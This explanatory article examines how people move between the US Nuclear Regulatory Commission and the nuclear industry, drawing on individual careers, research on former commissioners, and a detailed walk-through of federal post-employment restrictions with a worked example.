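# The revolving door between nuclear regulators and the nuclear industry, and the rules that restrict it

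## What is the revolving door in nuclear regulation, and why is it disputed?

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, in either direction. In nuclear power, it involves the inspectors, engineers, lawyers and commissioners of bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the staff of companies that build and run reactors. The OECD's *Post-Public Employment*, a 2010 survey of 30 mostly wealthy member countries, used the term more broadly, for any movement between public and private jobs. The great majority of those countries had basic rules against conflicts of interest after public service, but few had adapted them to regulators.

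People disagree about how this movement affects safety. Critics fear that officials go easy on companies that may one day employ them. Defenders reply that a regulator needs people who know how a reactor runs, and that many of them learned it in the industry. Until 1974 a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought its safety rules too weak. Congress broke up the commission through the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974, and made the new NRC responsible only for regulation (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Any suspicion that the NRC still leans towards the industry therefore concerns the problem it was created to fix.

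### What a nuclear regulator does, and to whom

A nuclear regulator writes the safety rules for reactors, decides who may build and run them, checks that plants comply, and penalises those that do not. The NRC's *How We Regulate* lists these jobs as rulemaking, licensing, inspection and enforcement. Licensing continues for as long as a plant exists, since it includes renewals, amendments and transfers as well as the first permission. *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the NRC had approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a 300-megawatt unit for the Tennessee Valley Authority at Oak Ridge. Inspection brings regulator and industry closer together, because the NRC's resident inspectors work at the plant among the people whose work they check. The law firm Morgan Lewis counted 71 "escalated"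 enforcement actions in 2025, the class that the NRC keeps for more serious violations, and some were against individuals rather than companies.

A licensee is a company that holds a licence to build or run a nuclear facility. Vendors, such as Westinghouse and the newer firms TerraPower and X-energy, design and sell reactors. Contractors supply parts, maintenance and engineering. Consultancies and law firms help applicants through the licensing process. A former official can spend a whole second career serving the industry from a consultancy or law firm, and a rule that covered only jobs with licensees would not restrict that work.

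The NRC has two sorts of official, and the revolving door works differently for each. Five commissioners lead the agency. The president nominates and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, staggered so that one expires every June 30, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They set policy, issue orders to licensees and rule on disputes. By statute, the president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a Columbia University roundtable at which former NRC officials discussed this protection, which is now much weaker. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, the first dismissal of a sitting commissioner in the agency's history, and the Supreme Court has since affirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president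 has the authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, as *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) sets out.

Below the commissioners are the career staff, who answer to an Executive Director for Operations. There were about 2,700 of them at the end of the 2023 fiscal year, and there have been fewer since. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) describes how they are hired by open competition, in which a panel ranks the qualified applicants and a manager picks from the best of them. Staff have no fixed term and may stay until retirement or leave next month, whereas commissioners know from the first day when their terms will run out, so they always have reason to think about what they will do next. Commissioners vote on large questions, often in writing and with reasons, while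 inspectors make small judgements every week about whether a fault deserves a formal finding, and few outsiders look at those judgements.

### Four kinds of movement

People use "revolving door" loosely for at least four different things. The careers below show the routes, and none of them implies misconduct.

Some people move from the industry to the regulator. Matthew Marzano, for example, was a reactor operator at Constellation's Braidwood plant before he became an NRC commissioner. People with this background know from experience how a control room works. The worry is that they may also bring friendships, financial ties, or a settled view of which rules are a nuisance.

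Moves from regulator to industry attract the most attention. In June 2026, for example, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) announced that Adam Gendelman, an NRC lawyer, had joined its energy practice. Such moves raise two concerns. Officials may act with a future employer in mind before they leave, and afterwards the new employer gains their contacts and their knowledge of how the agency makes decisions.

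Some people move in both directions during their careers. Douglas Weaver worked at the NRC for nearly 20 years, beginning as a reactor engineer and qualifying as a resident inspector. He was later vice president for global nuclear regulatory affairs at Westinghouse, and then ran his own company providing regulatory and licensing support to the industry. He returned to the NRC as a commissioner in December 2025, and his current term runs to June 2031, according to the NRC (2026). The chairman, Ho Nieh, followed a similar path, working at the agency for more than 20 years and then becoming a vice president at the plant operator Southern Nuclear. Rules for officials leaving the regulator do not cover their return from industry, which needs separate rules.

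Secondment is a temporary posting in another organisation, after which the person normally returns to their original employer. American officials usually call it a detail. Marzano spent about two years on detail from Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, to the Senate committee that oversees the NRC. More recently, NRC staff have helped the Department of Energy with its own reactor reviews, according to a participant at the roundtable that Bowen and Ponangi summarised. Neither posting was with a licensee. When a regulator borrows someone from a company, that person's salary or next promotion may still depend on the company, so there is a conflict of interest from the start, although everybody can see it.

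### Why people cross over

Few employers need reactor expertise. Fletcher cites Energy Information Administration figures showing that the United States had 94 commercial reactors at 54 plants in March 2026. Some companies own several plants, so there are fewer owners to work for than plants. An engineer who can judge whether an emergency cooling system will work has few options besides operators, vendors, consultancies, national laboratories, the Navy and the regulator.

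Those employers also recruit from the same places. One common source is the Navy, which runs its own reactors. Nieh and Marzano both taught in its nuclear power programme, and Weaver was a naval officer for two decades. The Office of the Inspector General found that the NRC sent recruiters to more than 50 events in the 2023 fiscal year, some of them industry hiring events. At the time, the NRC took an average of 148 days to fill a post, against a federal target of 80, and the auditors warned that such delays risked losing applicants to other offers. By May 2026 NRC managers were reporting 53 days for outside hires. That looks like a large improvement, although the two figures are not fully comparable, because the auditors counted the days until a recruit started work and the managers counted only until the recruit accepted the job.

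At the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), the agency's chief human capital officer, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that 510 permanent employees had left between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, while 59 had joined. About two thirds of those who left retired, and most of the others resigned. Golder described a wave of senior leaders who had retired or gone to industry, but her breakdown didn't show where people went after leaving. Those counted as retired could have started work as consultants within days. In exit surveys, the top reasons for leaving were telework, stress and pay. Mike King, the agency's Executive Director for Operations, said that legal limits were restricting the bonuses meant to keep senior staff.

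The NRC and the companies it regulates compete to hire the same people, and plans for new reactors are raising demand on both sides. Some people would move between them even if nobody tried to buy influence.

### What the rules can forbid

Most of the rules are meant to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The revolving door can lead to capture, and the best-known nuclear example is Japan's custom of *amakudari*, in which retired officials are placed in companies their ministry had overseen. But a regulator can also be captured without anyone changing jobs. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, complained to E&E News in *How the NRC lost its independence* of "politicians and the industry influencing the regulator", referring to instructions from the White House and other agencies.

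The main safeguard while an official is in office is recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision because of a personal, financial or employment interest in it. For instance, a commissioner who recently worked for a vendor might take no part in deciding that vendor's application.

Other safeguards begin when the official leaves. A post-employment restriction limits what former officials may do or whom they may work for, and the fixed time during which it applies is called a cooling-off period. One main type, the representation ban, lets former officials take a job but bars them from contacting the government on certain matters for their new employer. The other, the employment ban, bars them from taking the job for a set time.

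Suppose an engineer at a nuclear regulator has led the review of a power company's request to extend a reactor's licence, and the company then offers her a job. Under a two-year representation ban, she can start immediately and help her new colleagues draft answers to the regulator's questions, but she cannot sign the letter, phone her old team, or speak for the company at a meeting with them until the ban ends. Under a two-year employment ban, she cannot join the company until the two years are up, even for work unrelated to the regulator.

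The choice between a representation ban and an employment ban depends on which harm one is worried about. A representation ban limits former officials' use of their contacts. It does very little about the suspicion that an official reviewed a company gently to earn a job offer, because the company can still hire her. An employment ban removes or at least delays that reward, but it also restricts honest officials and may make it harder for the regulator to recruit. American law relies mainly on representation bans.

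### Two rival claims, and what would support them

Critics argue that the revolving door makes regulation less rigorous. An inspector who hopes to work for a utility may let a marginal fault pass. A former official who now works for the industry may get a hearing from the regulator that a stranger would not. A regulator who spent years in the industry may, without any dishonesty, share its view of which risks matter.

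Showing that the prospect of an industry job makes inspectors more lenient requires evidence about their decisions, not just a count of moves. It would suggest such an effect if inspectors who later joined a licensee wrote fewer or milder findings than colleagues who inspected the same plants and stayed with the regulator, especially if the difference grew as their departure approached and shrank where a ban ruled out the job. Comparing the same plants matters because a well-run plant gives any inspector less to report and may also be a more attractive employer. Even in such a comparison, the difference might arise because people who were lenient all along prefer to work in industry. The incentive could also make inspectors stricter, since an inspector might impress a future employer by being hard to fool.

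The argument for the revolving door is that it gives regulators expertise they cannot get otherwise. A former operator may notice that a procedure that looks sound on paper would fail on a night shift. Good engineers may also be more willing to spend some years in government if they can leave without penalty.

Few people doubt that experience of running a plant is useful to a regulator, so the claim depends mostly on whether the regulator could get that knowledge otherwise. The NRC has other sources. It trains its own recruits in an 18-month apprenticeship, with at least one rotation at a regional office or a plant, and expected 30 apprentices in 2026. It has also drawn on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body, for its new management model without having to hire anyone. The claim would gain support if staff with industry experience found serious problems that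 equally senior colleagues missed, or if vacancies rose and applicants got weaker after a country tightened its rules. It would lose much of its force if inspectors the regulator trained itself did just as well. Thirty apprentices do not replace 510 leavers, but pay or working conditions could explain the shortfall as easily as any restriction on later jobs.

Both claims could be true, even of the same person. For commissioners, it may never be possible to tell. Geiger, who compared the backgrounds of all 42 people to have held the office, points out that nobody has shown a correlation between any background and performance in the job, and that no objective measure of performance exists. Political pressure to approve reactors faster makes it even harder to tell. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, directed the NRC to facilitate the deployment of nuclear technology, and a presidential order of May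 2025 required it to rewrite its regulations wholesale. Nieh has argued that soaring demand for electricity requires regulators to license reactors more quickly (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). If approvals do speed up under a chairman who came from Southern Nuclear, his career will be only one possible explanation, and probably not the first to consider. It would be more informative to compare career staff who decided similar cases under the same policy, some of whom later left for the industry while others stayed.

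## Who moves between the US nuclear regulator and the industry, and how often?

Comparing officials who left for the industry with those who stayed requires knowing who left and where they went. Few people have been NRC commissioners, so a reader can piece together much of this from public biographies. For the career staff, who do most of the regulating, little information is available beyond individual names.

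### Former commissioners

Seventeen people have left the commission for good since the start of 2000, according to the NRC's list of former members. One, Edward McGaffigan, died in office in 2007, so 16 could take another job. The table shows the first post with a known date that five of those 16 held after leaving. Each gap is an upper limit on the time between leaving and taking paid work, because any of the five may have done other paid work sooner.

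| Commissioner | Earlier work | Left the NRC | Later post | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Merrifield | Not traced | June 2007 | Shaw, an engineering company | 11 weeks |
| Dale Klein | Defense Department | March 2010 | University of Texas System | 9 months |
| William Magwood | Not traced | August 2014 | OECD Nuclear Energy Agency | Little or none |
| Stephen Burns | NRC lawyer, later its general counsel; OECD Nuclear Energy Agency | April 2019 | Board of Radiant, a reactor developer | 3 years 9 months |
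| Kristine Svinicki | State and federal government | January 2021 | Board of Southern Company, a utility group | 9 months |

The figure for Merrifield is based on the date of a letter complaining about his new job, quoted in Project On Government Oversight's *Former NRC Commissioner Moves Through Revolving Door*. Burns and Svinicki took board seats, and directors usually oversee a company's strategy rather than deal with its regulator day to day. Svinicki joined Southern's board in October 2021, according to Nuclear News' *NRC returns to full strength with Caputo, Crowell confirmations* (2022). She also joined the board of TerraPower, whose chief executive welcomed her expertise in nuclear innovation and regulation. Burns (2023), in *Why I Believe in Radiant*, recalled starting at the NRC as a young lawyer seven months before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He had worked in nuclear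 law and regulation for about four decades when he joined Radiant.

Klein is harder to classify. His first dated post was at a university, so a count based only on next jobs would record a move to academia. But NuScale Power's *Dr. Dale E. Klein* also lists board seats at two companies, AVANTech and Los Alamos Technical Associates, and the chair of a reform committee for Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant.

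Magwood went to an intergovernmental body and still faced a complaint about a conflict of interest. Friends of the Earth's *Revolving doors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2014) describes a letter in which the campaign group and 33 allies asked the NRC to postpone two votes until he had left. They argued that he already owed allegiance to his future employer. A ban on joining licensees would not have prevented the conflict they alleged.

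The table covers only five of the 16 former commissioners. Four of them, Merrifield, Klein, Burns and Svinicki, did some work for the industry after leaving, so the share who did is at least 25%. If all 11 people missing from the table did so too, it would be 15 in 16, or 94%. The share also depends on how many years after departure are counted. The table shows only Merrifield and Svinicki taking an industry post within a year, but Burns would also count in a five-year rate. That rate would have to leave out Jeffery Baran, Christopher Hanson and Annie Caputo, who all left in 2023 or later and have not yet been out for five years.

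### What a fuller count found

The better method is to trace everyone. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, came close to this for an earlier period, using a database of 755 people who served on 17 independent US regulatory commissions between 1887 and 2000. The database covers the 25 people who had joined the NRC by 2000 and 36 members of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.

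Across all 17 bodies, 12% of commissioners took their first job after office with a company their commission had regulated. Another 19% went to law or consulting firms and 7% to lobbying firms. The share who went to "industry" is therefore between 12% and 38%, depending on which of these jobs count. The 38% figure is probably too high, since a lawyer at a large firm may never act for a company she used to regulate, but the 12% figure leaves out consultants who work almost entirely for such companies. Neither figure measures how often NRC commissioners move to the industry, because only about 8% of the sample were nuclear commissioners. The rest included people who regulated railways, broadcasting and the stock market.

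Katic's dissertation examined whether employers hired former commissioners for their knowledge or their contacts. It measured knowledge by years in office, and contacts by the number of colleagues still on the commission who had served with the person for at least a year. Among the 585 commissioners with usable records, each extra year in office raised the odds of a first job with a regulated company, law firm or consultancy by about 7%, other things being equal. Each remaining colleague raised the odds of a job in law or consulting by about 20%. Katic concluded that employers want both knowledge and contacts.

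The result for contacts is the weaker of the two. When Katic set the minimum shared service for counting a colleague at 30 days, 90 days or three years, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Years in office also probably reflect more than knowledge. A commissioner who stays for a decade gets to know hundreds of staff, and an employer may value those contacts at least as much as her grasp of the rules.

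Commissioners who had worked in the regulated industry before joining a commission had nearly three times the odds of taking their first job afterwards with a regulated company, law firm or consultancy. They did not necessarily return to the same employer. Chairmen were no more likely than other members to take such a job.

A separate chapter examined decisions rather than careers, using the Department of Agriculture's approvals of genetically modified seeds from 1995 to 2010. Companies linked to an official through a past or future job got more favourable outcomes while that person was still at the department, and the advantage disappeared once the official moved to the company. This is some evidence for the critics' suspicion about future employers, but it concerns seed approvals, not nuclear regulation. Companies with poor regulatory records were also more likely to form such links.

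### The present commission

Three of the five present commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, which is unusual. Geiger's table puts the share at 19% of all 42 people who have ever served. That makes eight people, and since three of them are in office now, only five of the 37 earlier commissioners had such a background. (The text of the same article has 21%, which would make it six.)

The chairman, Ho Nieh, rose from resident inspector to director of the NRC office that licenses reactors and oversees operating ones. He joined Southern Nuclear in March 2021 as vice president of regulatory affairs. Southern Nuclear belongs to Southern Company, so one utility group took on a former head of the NRC's reactor office and a former NRC chairman, Svinicki, in one year.

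Nieh returned to the NRC directly from the industry. He was a Southern Nuclear vice president when President Trump nominated him in July 2025 (Camacho, *Trump nominates nuclear executive to the NRC*, 2025), and immediately before his appointment he was on loan from the company to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (NRC, *Chairman Ho K. Nieh*, 2026). He became a commissioner on 4 December 2025 and chairman five weeks later. A Southern Nuclear spokesperson praised his experience, his understanding of nuclear power and his "relationships" (Nuclear News, *Ho Nieh nominated to the NRC*). Many of those relationships must have been with other regulators, since he had spent far longer at the NRC than at Southern. He was still chairman in November 2026 (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

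Douglas Weaver was away from the NRC for much longer. He left in 2012, when he was deputy director of the division for spent fuel storage and transport, worked at Westinghouse from 2013 to 2022 and ran his own consultancy from 2023, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weaver sworn in as commissioner for a new term* (2026). NRC's *Commissioner Douglas W. Weaver* (2026) says his Westinghouse work included supporting a 40-year licence renewal at a fuel plant and numerous licence amendments for the company's AP1000 reactor. He therefore knows licence applications as both a regulator and an applicant, and spent the 13 years before his appointment on the applicant's side. The Senate confirmed his second term in June 2026 by 46 votes to 43, but it voted on nearly 50 nominees at once, so the result is weak evidence of what senators thought of his career.

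Geiger also says Weaver was a vice president at Holtec, another nuclear supplier. His official biography doesn't mention that post, so a count of moves based only on official biographies would miss it.

The third member with industry experience is Matthew Marzano, the former reactor operator. He is a Democrat, while Nieh and Weaver are Republicans, according to Nuclear News' *The NRC is back to five commissioners* (2026), so presidents of both parties have chosen people from the industry. The other two members, the Democrat Bradley Crowell and the Republican David Wright, had not worked in the industry. Crowell has served since 2022. Wright had served for more than seven years when he became chairman in January 2025, and he became an ordinary member again when Nieh took over.

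More commissioners come from politics than from industry. By Geiger's count, 14 of the 20 commissioners since 1996 (70%) had worked for Congress or the White House, or as political appointees in agencies dealing with nuclear matters. In the commission's early decades, about 20% of commissioners had such backgrounds.

### Seth Cohen and Standard Nuclear

Even a complete count of former NRC employees would miss some moves. Seth Cohen was a lawyer at the Department of Energy who also served as a senior adviser to the NRC and sat on the NRC steering committee that oversaw the rewriting of its safety rules. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that he was five years out of law school and had no significant experience of nuclear law when he entered government through the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. He became the Energy Department's chief counsel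 for nuclear policy in November 2025.

ProPublica reviewed records of a 2025 meeting at which Cohen told officials to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". It also reported that NRC ethics officials warned him after he handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a company that wants to build reactors. Cohen did not respond to ProPublica's requests for comment.

Cohen left the government in June 2026. *DOE nuclear legal exec leaves; international nominee has hearing* (Barber, 2026) reported his departure on 25 June. Seven weeks later, on 14 August, Standard Nuclear announced that he had joined its board. The company cited his legal, regulatory and federal policy experience, according to *Standard Nuclear adds Cohen to board of directors* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). Because he had so little background in the field before 2025, most of the nuclear expertise and contacts he brought to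 the board must have come from his time in government.

Standard Nuclear makes TRISO fuel (tiny coated uranium particles for advanced reactors) and depends heavily on Cohen's former department. It was the first company the department conditionally selected for a pilot programme to build fuel plants (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces First Pilot Project for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Lines*). Companies in the programme seek authorisation from the department instead of approval from the NRC (American Nuclear Society, *Standard Nuclear executes OTA with DOE*, 2025). By July 2026 the department had approved preliminary safety analyses for the company's plants in Tennessee and Idaho, and had included it among the firms receiving enriched uranium (American Nuclear Society, *Standard Nuclear plans TRISO production at two new facilities in 2026*, 2026).

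None of this shows that Cohen handled the company's business while in office. But counting only people on the NRC's payroll is too narrow, because the Energy Department now grants some of the safety approvals that a nuclear company would otherwise seek from the NRC, and Cohen contributed to the NRC's rules while employed elsewhere.

### Career staff

There appears to be no published count of where NRC staff go when they leave. ProPublica analysed the agency's weekly reports and federal personnel data and found that departures since January 2025 were heaviest in the teams for reactor and materials safety and among people with ten years or more at the agency. Those are the people licensees and vendors would most like to hire, but the figures do not show how many they hired.

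The NRC most recently filled its three most senior operating posts with its own career employees, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). Mike King became executive director, with Sabrina Atack and Caroline Carusone as his deputies. Ten posts at about the level of office director still had no permanent holder in January 2026. The new general counsel, David Taggart, is an oil and gas lawyer who came from the Energy Department rather than a nuclear company.

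For moves in the other direction, the only evidence is individual cases, such as those of Nieh, Weaver and the lawyer Adam Gendelman, and they are not a representative sample. A law firm issues a press release when it hires an NRC lawyer, and a nominee to the commission gets an official biography, but nobody announces when a mid-ranking inspector joins a plant's maintenance department or retires without taking another job.

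Even a complete list of the people who moved is not enough to calculate a rate. For inspectors, that also requires the total number who left the regulator, including those who retired or went to teach. Suppose 20 inspectors who left in the past ten years now work for licensees. They would be 5% of those who left if the total was 400, but 40% if it was 50. Everyone who left also has to be followed for the same length of time.

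The share of leavers who join licensees shows what inspectors do after they leave, but it overstates how likely a current inspector is to move to a licensee in any given year, because most inspectors stay. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 inspectors and 50 leave each year, ten of them for licensees. Those ten are 20% of the leavers but only 1% of the inspectors. If these rates stayed constant, about 13% of the inspectors who started together would have gone to a licensee within 20 years. More than 13% might have had the possibility in mind while they worked, since some people hope for an offer that never comes.

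The NRC could add a question about the next employer to its exit surveys and publish the totals by grade and office. It would need to ask again a year or two later to catch people who retire before they start consulting.

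## What may a former NRC employee do for a nuclear company?

A former NRC employee may work for anyone, including a licensee whose plant she used to inspect, as the NRC (2021) tells departing staff in its guidance. Commissioners and junior inspectors are equally free to join a reactor vendor under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Personnel* title. The law mainly restricts former officials' contact with the government on their new employer's behalf.

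Most of the restrictions come from 18 U.S.C. 207, a federal criminal law that Congress enacted in 1962 and has amended many times since. It applies to the whole executive branch and has no special provisions for nuclear safety. Three of its bans matter most to people leaving the NRC, and a senior official may be under all three in her first year out. Each ban applies to the former official personally, so a colleague at her new company may make a phone call that she is barred from making.

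### The lifetime ban on cases an employee worked on

The first ban covers everyone who has worked at the NRC, even temporary consultants and summer interns. It applies to any "particular matter involving specific parties", meaning a case about identified parties such as a licence application, a contract or an enforcement action, in which they took part personally and substantially. Former employees may never try to influence a federal agency or court about such a case on behalf of anyone except the United States. In an example on the NRC's *Post-Employment Restrictions* page, an employee who was directly involved in an enforcement action may not later represent the licensee in that action. This ban would not stop her from representing the same licensee in a different action.

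The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*. A small part in a case can be enough to trigger the permanent ban. In one example, the ban applies to a tax lawyer who advised a colleague on strategy early in a lawsuit, even though she had nothing more to do with it and the lawsuit ran for another ten years. Approving a critical step or deliberately delaying action on a file to affect the outcome counts as substantial participation, but scheduling meetings or checking a budget does not. Managers participate personally if they directly and actively supervise the people doing the work.

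The ban lasts as long as the case does. An enforcement action may close within months, but with a reactor licence it can be hard to tell when one case ends and another begins. To decide whether two cases count as one, officials have to consider whether they involve the same facts, related parties and issues, and the same confidential information, and how much time has passed. Under the regulation, amending or extending a contract does not usually create a new case. The regulation has no equivalent passage for licences, so a former reviewer who wants to represent a company in a later licence renewal would be wise to ask an ethics official first.

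A case can also begin before anyone files an application. In another of the regulation's examples, a company asks a regulator which studies to run on a new product. An official who did much to shape the regulator's advice may not represent the company when it formally applies. The same reasoning should apply to an NRC engineer who advises a reactor developer on a particular design before the developer seeks a licence.

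General rules fall outside this ban, even when they affect very few companies. The regulation gives the example of a Food and Drug Administration employee who drafts a rule for a type of medical device that only three or four manufacturers make or are developing. The rule counts as general because other companies could enter the market later, so the employee may represent one of the existing manufacturers about it after leaving. NRC rules for advanced reactors could fall outside the ban for the same reason. The gap is large while NRC staff are rewriting the agency's regulations. An engineer who drafted a new rule could join a developer and immediately argue with the NRC about its meaning, provided she was not senior enough for the one-year ban. But if she had helped to defend the rule in court, she could not represent the challengers in that lawsuit, because a lawsuit has specific parties.

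### What counts as contact

A former employee makes a "communication" when she passes on any information, by any means, and intends the government to know it comes from her. She makes an "appearance" when she is physically present before government employees, even if she says nothing. Neither is illegal unless she intends to influence the government, which usually means seeking an approval or another discretionary decision, or taking a side in a dispute.

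A former official may phone her old agency to ask for the date of a client's licence hearing, but she may not ask whether it could be earlier. She also may not send in test data to support an application, even if every figure is correct, because the purpose is to win approval. If she attends a meeting as her company's paid adviser, her presence alone can be an attempt to influence the agency. She may sit unnoticed at the back of a public meeting. If a dispute breaks out at a routine meeting, she has to stay out of the discussion and may have to leave the room.

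These distinctions matter at a nuclear plant, where NRC inspectors work alongside the licensee's employees. Under NRC guidance, even recently departed senior officials may do business at a plant and meet NRC staff there, as long as they do not try to influence the staff on agency business. Former employees may also speak about a case at a large conference that the government does not sponsor, or write about it in a newspaper.

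The lifetime ban does not cover communications with Congress. A former NRC lawyer could therefore ask a senator's staff to press the NRC about a case she had handled. She would have to stop if an NRC employee joined the meeting in an official capacity, because she would then be making her arguments to the agency too.

### Work behind the scenes

The biggest gap in the lifetime ban and the two shorter ones is behind-the-scenes work. According to the NRC, a former employee may write a paper for her new employer describing which NRC staff to contact about a case she worked on. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a former official advises a company on both whom to contact and what to say. A former employee may do either as long as she doesn't contact the government herself. But if a report carries her consultancy's name and she expects her old agency to recognise her as its author,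 it counts as her own communication with the agency, even if someone else submits it.

Former employees also may not use or share confidential information. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026), which explains the same federal law to its own staff, says that behind-the-scenes help may not include protected nonpublic information. It would be fairly easy to show that a former reviewer had passed on a confidential document, but much harder to show that she had drawn on a confidential discussion when she told her new colleagues which arguments her old branch finds weak. Katic found that employers value former commissioners' knowledge as well as their contacts, and these bans still allow former officials to sell most of what they know.

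### The two-year ban for supervisors

The second ban covers cases that a supervisor was responsible for but did not work on. For two years after leaving government, she may not try to influence a federal agency or court about any such case that was pending under her authority during her last year of service. The NRC gives the example of a supervisor who assigns a proposed licence amendment to a subordinate within a year of retiring. She may not represent the licensee on that amendment for two years after she retires, even if she never looked at it.

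Every supervisor up the chain of command has official responsibility for a case, so the head of an agency is responsible for every case under consideration there. The ban applies even if a supervisor did not know about a case while in office, provided that by the time she contacts the government she knows or reasonably should know that it was pending under her. A manager who recuses herself from a company's case while seeking a job there remains responsible for it under this rule. Only a formal change to her duties, such as a new job description, ends that responsibility. Employees with no subordinates do not have official responsibility for their own assignments, but the lifetime ban may apply once they start work on a case.

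It is harder to tell whether temporary managers were responsible for a division's cases. Someone who fills in for three days while a director is at a conference may not become responsible for every case in the division. Factors that weigh against such responsibility include serving for no more than 60 days and filling in for a permanent director who is only temporarily away. Someone who spent several months running one of the NRC offices that lacked a permanent director would probably have become responsible for its cases.

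### The one-year ban for senior officials

The third ban applies only to senior officials, but it covers far more subjects. For one year after leaving, they may not contact the NRC on anyone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter, including general rules. The ban applies even if they never worked on the matter or it arose after they left.

Commissioners are senior officials under this rule. Career staff usually qualify through their basic pay, which must be at least 86.5% of the rate for level II of the Executive Schedule, the federal pay scale for top officials. Bonuses and adjustments for local living costs don't count. The Department of Commerce puts the threshold at $197,220 a year from 11 January 2026.

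The threshold falls within the pay range of the Senior Executive Service, the government's senior managers. In 2026 that range runs from $151,661 to $228,000 (Federal Register, 2026). An NRC executive on a basic salary of $195,000 could phone the agency about a new rule the day after leaving, while a colleague on $200,000 would have to wait a year, so officials near the threshold have a reason to care which side they are on.

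The one-year ban starts when a person leaves a senior position, which may be before she leaves the government. If she spends her last 12 months in a lower-paid post, the ban will have run out by the time she joins a company. The director of the Office of Government Ethics can exempt particular career posts at an agency's request, but only if the ban makes it seriously difficult for the agency to recruit qualified people and the exemption would not create a risk of undue influence.

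Two careers from the earlier table illustrate the ban. Jeffrey Merrifield had at least nine months of it left when he joined Shaw, and Kristine Svinicki had about three months left when she joined Southern Company's board. Both could take those posts immediately, but neither could ask the NRC for a decision on their new company's behalf while the ban lasted.

This ban covers only an official's former agency, and the NRC points out that a former senior official may still represent a company before the Department of Energy. That freedom matters more now than when Congress wrote the law, because the department now grants some safety approvals itself. However, if a senior NRC employee was on detail to the department during their last year of senior service, the ban covers both agencies.

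### Exceptions

Some exceptions apply to all three bans. Former officials may testify under oath, but in a matter covered by the lifetime ban they may serve as expert witnesses only for the United States or under a court order. They may also give the government scientific or technological information through procedures the agency accepts. This second exception could be valuable to the NRC, because the person who best understands a technical problem at a company may be a former NRC employee. But it covers only information, so an engineer who went on to argue for approval would lose its protection.

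The Secretary of State can approve work for an international body to which the United States belongs, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The president can waive the bans for up to 25 serving officials at a time so that they can return to a government-owned laboratory where they worked immediately before joining the government.

The one-year ban has further exceptions. A former senior official employed by a university, hospital, medical research organisation, or state or local government may contact the NRC on its behalf. This exception would have helped Dale Klein when he moved to the University of Texas System. Former senior officials may also make unpaid statements based on their own special knowledge.

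### Contracts, fees and foreign governments

The closest thing to an employment ban is in the rules on government purchasing. It applies to people who held certain positions on a contract worth more than $10 million, such as contracting officer or programme manager, or who decided to award it. For one year they may not accept pay from that contractor as an employee, director or consultant. The NRC's *Summary of Major Post-Employment Restrictions* adds that for two years the agency will not award a contract without competition to a former employee, or to a company in which one has a dominant stake. These rules protect the NRC's spending on its own suppliers and don't stop an inspector from joining a licensee.

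Lawyers and consultants who become partners in a firm also may not share in certain fees that the firm earned while they were still in government. The ban covers fees for representing clients before federal agencies or courts on matters in which the government had a substantial interest.

The law is stricter about work for foreign governments. For one year, former senior officials may not represent, aid or advise a foreign government or foreign political party that wants to influence American officials, including members of Congress. Even behind-the-scenes help is illegal, though former officials may give such help to an American reactor company. It is less clear how the rule treats state-owned foreign reactor builders. The statute uses another law's definition of a foreign government, and in May 2025 the paragraph reserved for the term in the Code of Federal Regulations was still blank.

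The NRC also recruits from the Navy, and the Constitution restricts foreign pay for retired officers. They need approval from their military service and the Secretary of State before they may accept pay from a foreign government, and the Department of Commerce warns that companies substantially owned by a foreign government may count as foreign governments. Officers who violate the rule have their military pensions suspended for as long as the violation lasts.

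### A worked case

Suppose a branch chief leaves the NRC on 31 January 2027 and joins a reactor vendor the next day. Her basic pay was below the senior threshold. She had personally reviewed the vendor's application for a new reactor (A), supervised an inspection of its factory (B), and helped write a general rule on advanced reactors (C). All three were still pending when she left. The table shows when she could contact the government about each on the vendor's behalf, and how that would change if she had done the same work as an office director with pay above the threshold.

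| Subject | Branch chief | Senior office director |
|---|---|---|
| Application A | Never, while the case lasts | Never, while the case lasts |
| Inspection B, if she actively directed it | Never, while the case lasts | Never, while the case lasts |
| Inspection B, if she only had authority over it | After 31 January 2029 | After 31 January 2029 |
| Rule C | At once | At once with other agencies; after 31 January 2028 with the NRC |
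| A new case that opens after she leaves | At once | At once with other agencies; after 31 January 2028 with the NRC |

Which ban, if any, applies to inspection B depends on how she supervised it. If she told the inspectors what to examine and went through their findings with them, she took part personally and the lifetime ban applies. If she only assigned the job and had the power to overrule them, the two-year ban applies, unless the inspection closed more than a year before she left, in which case neither ban does.

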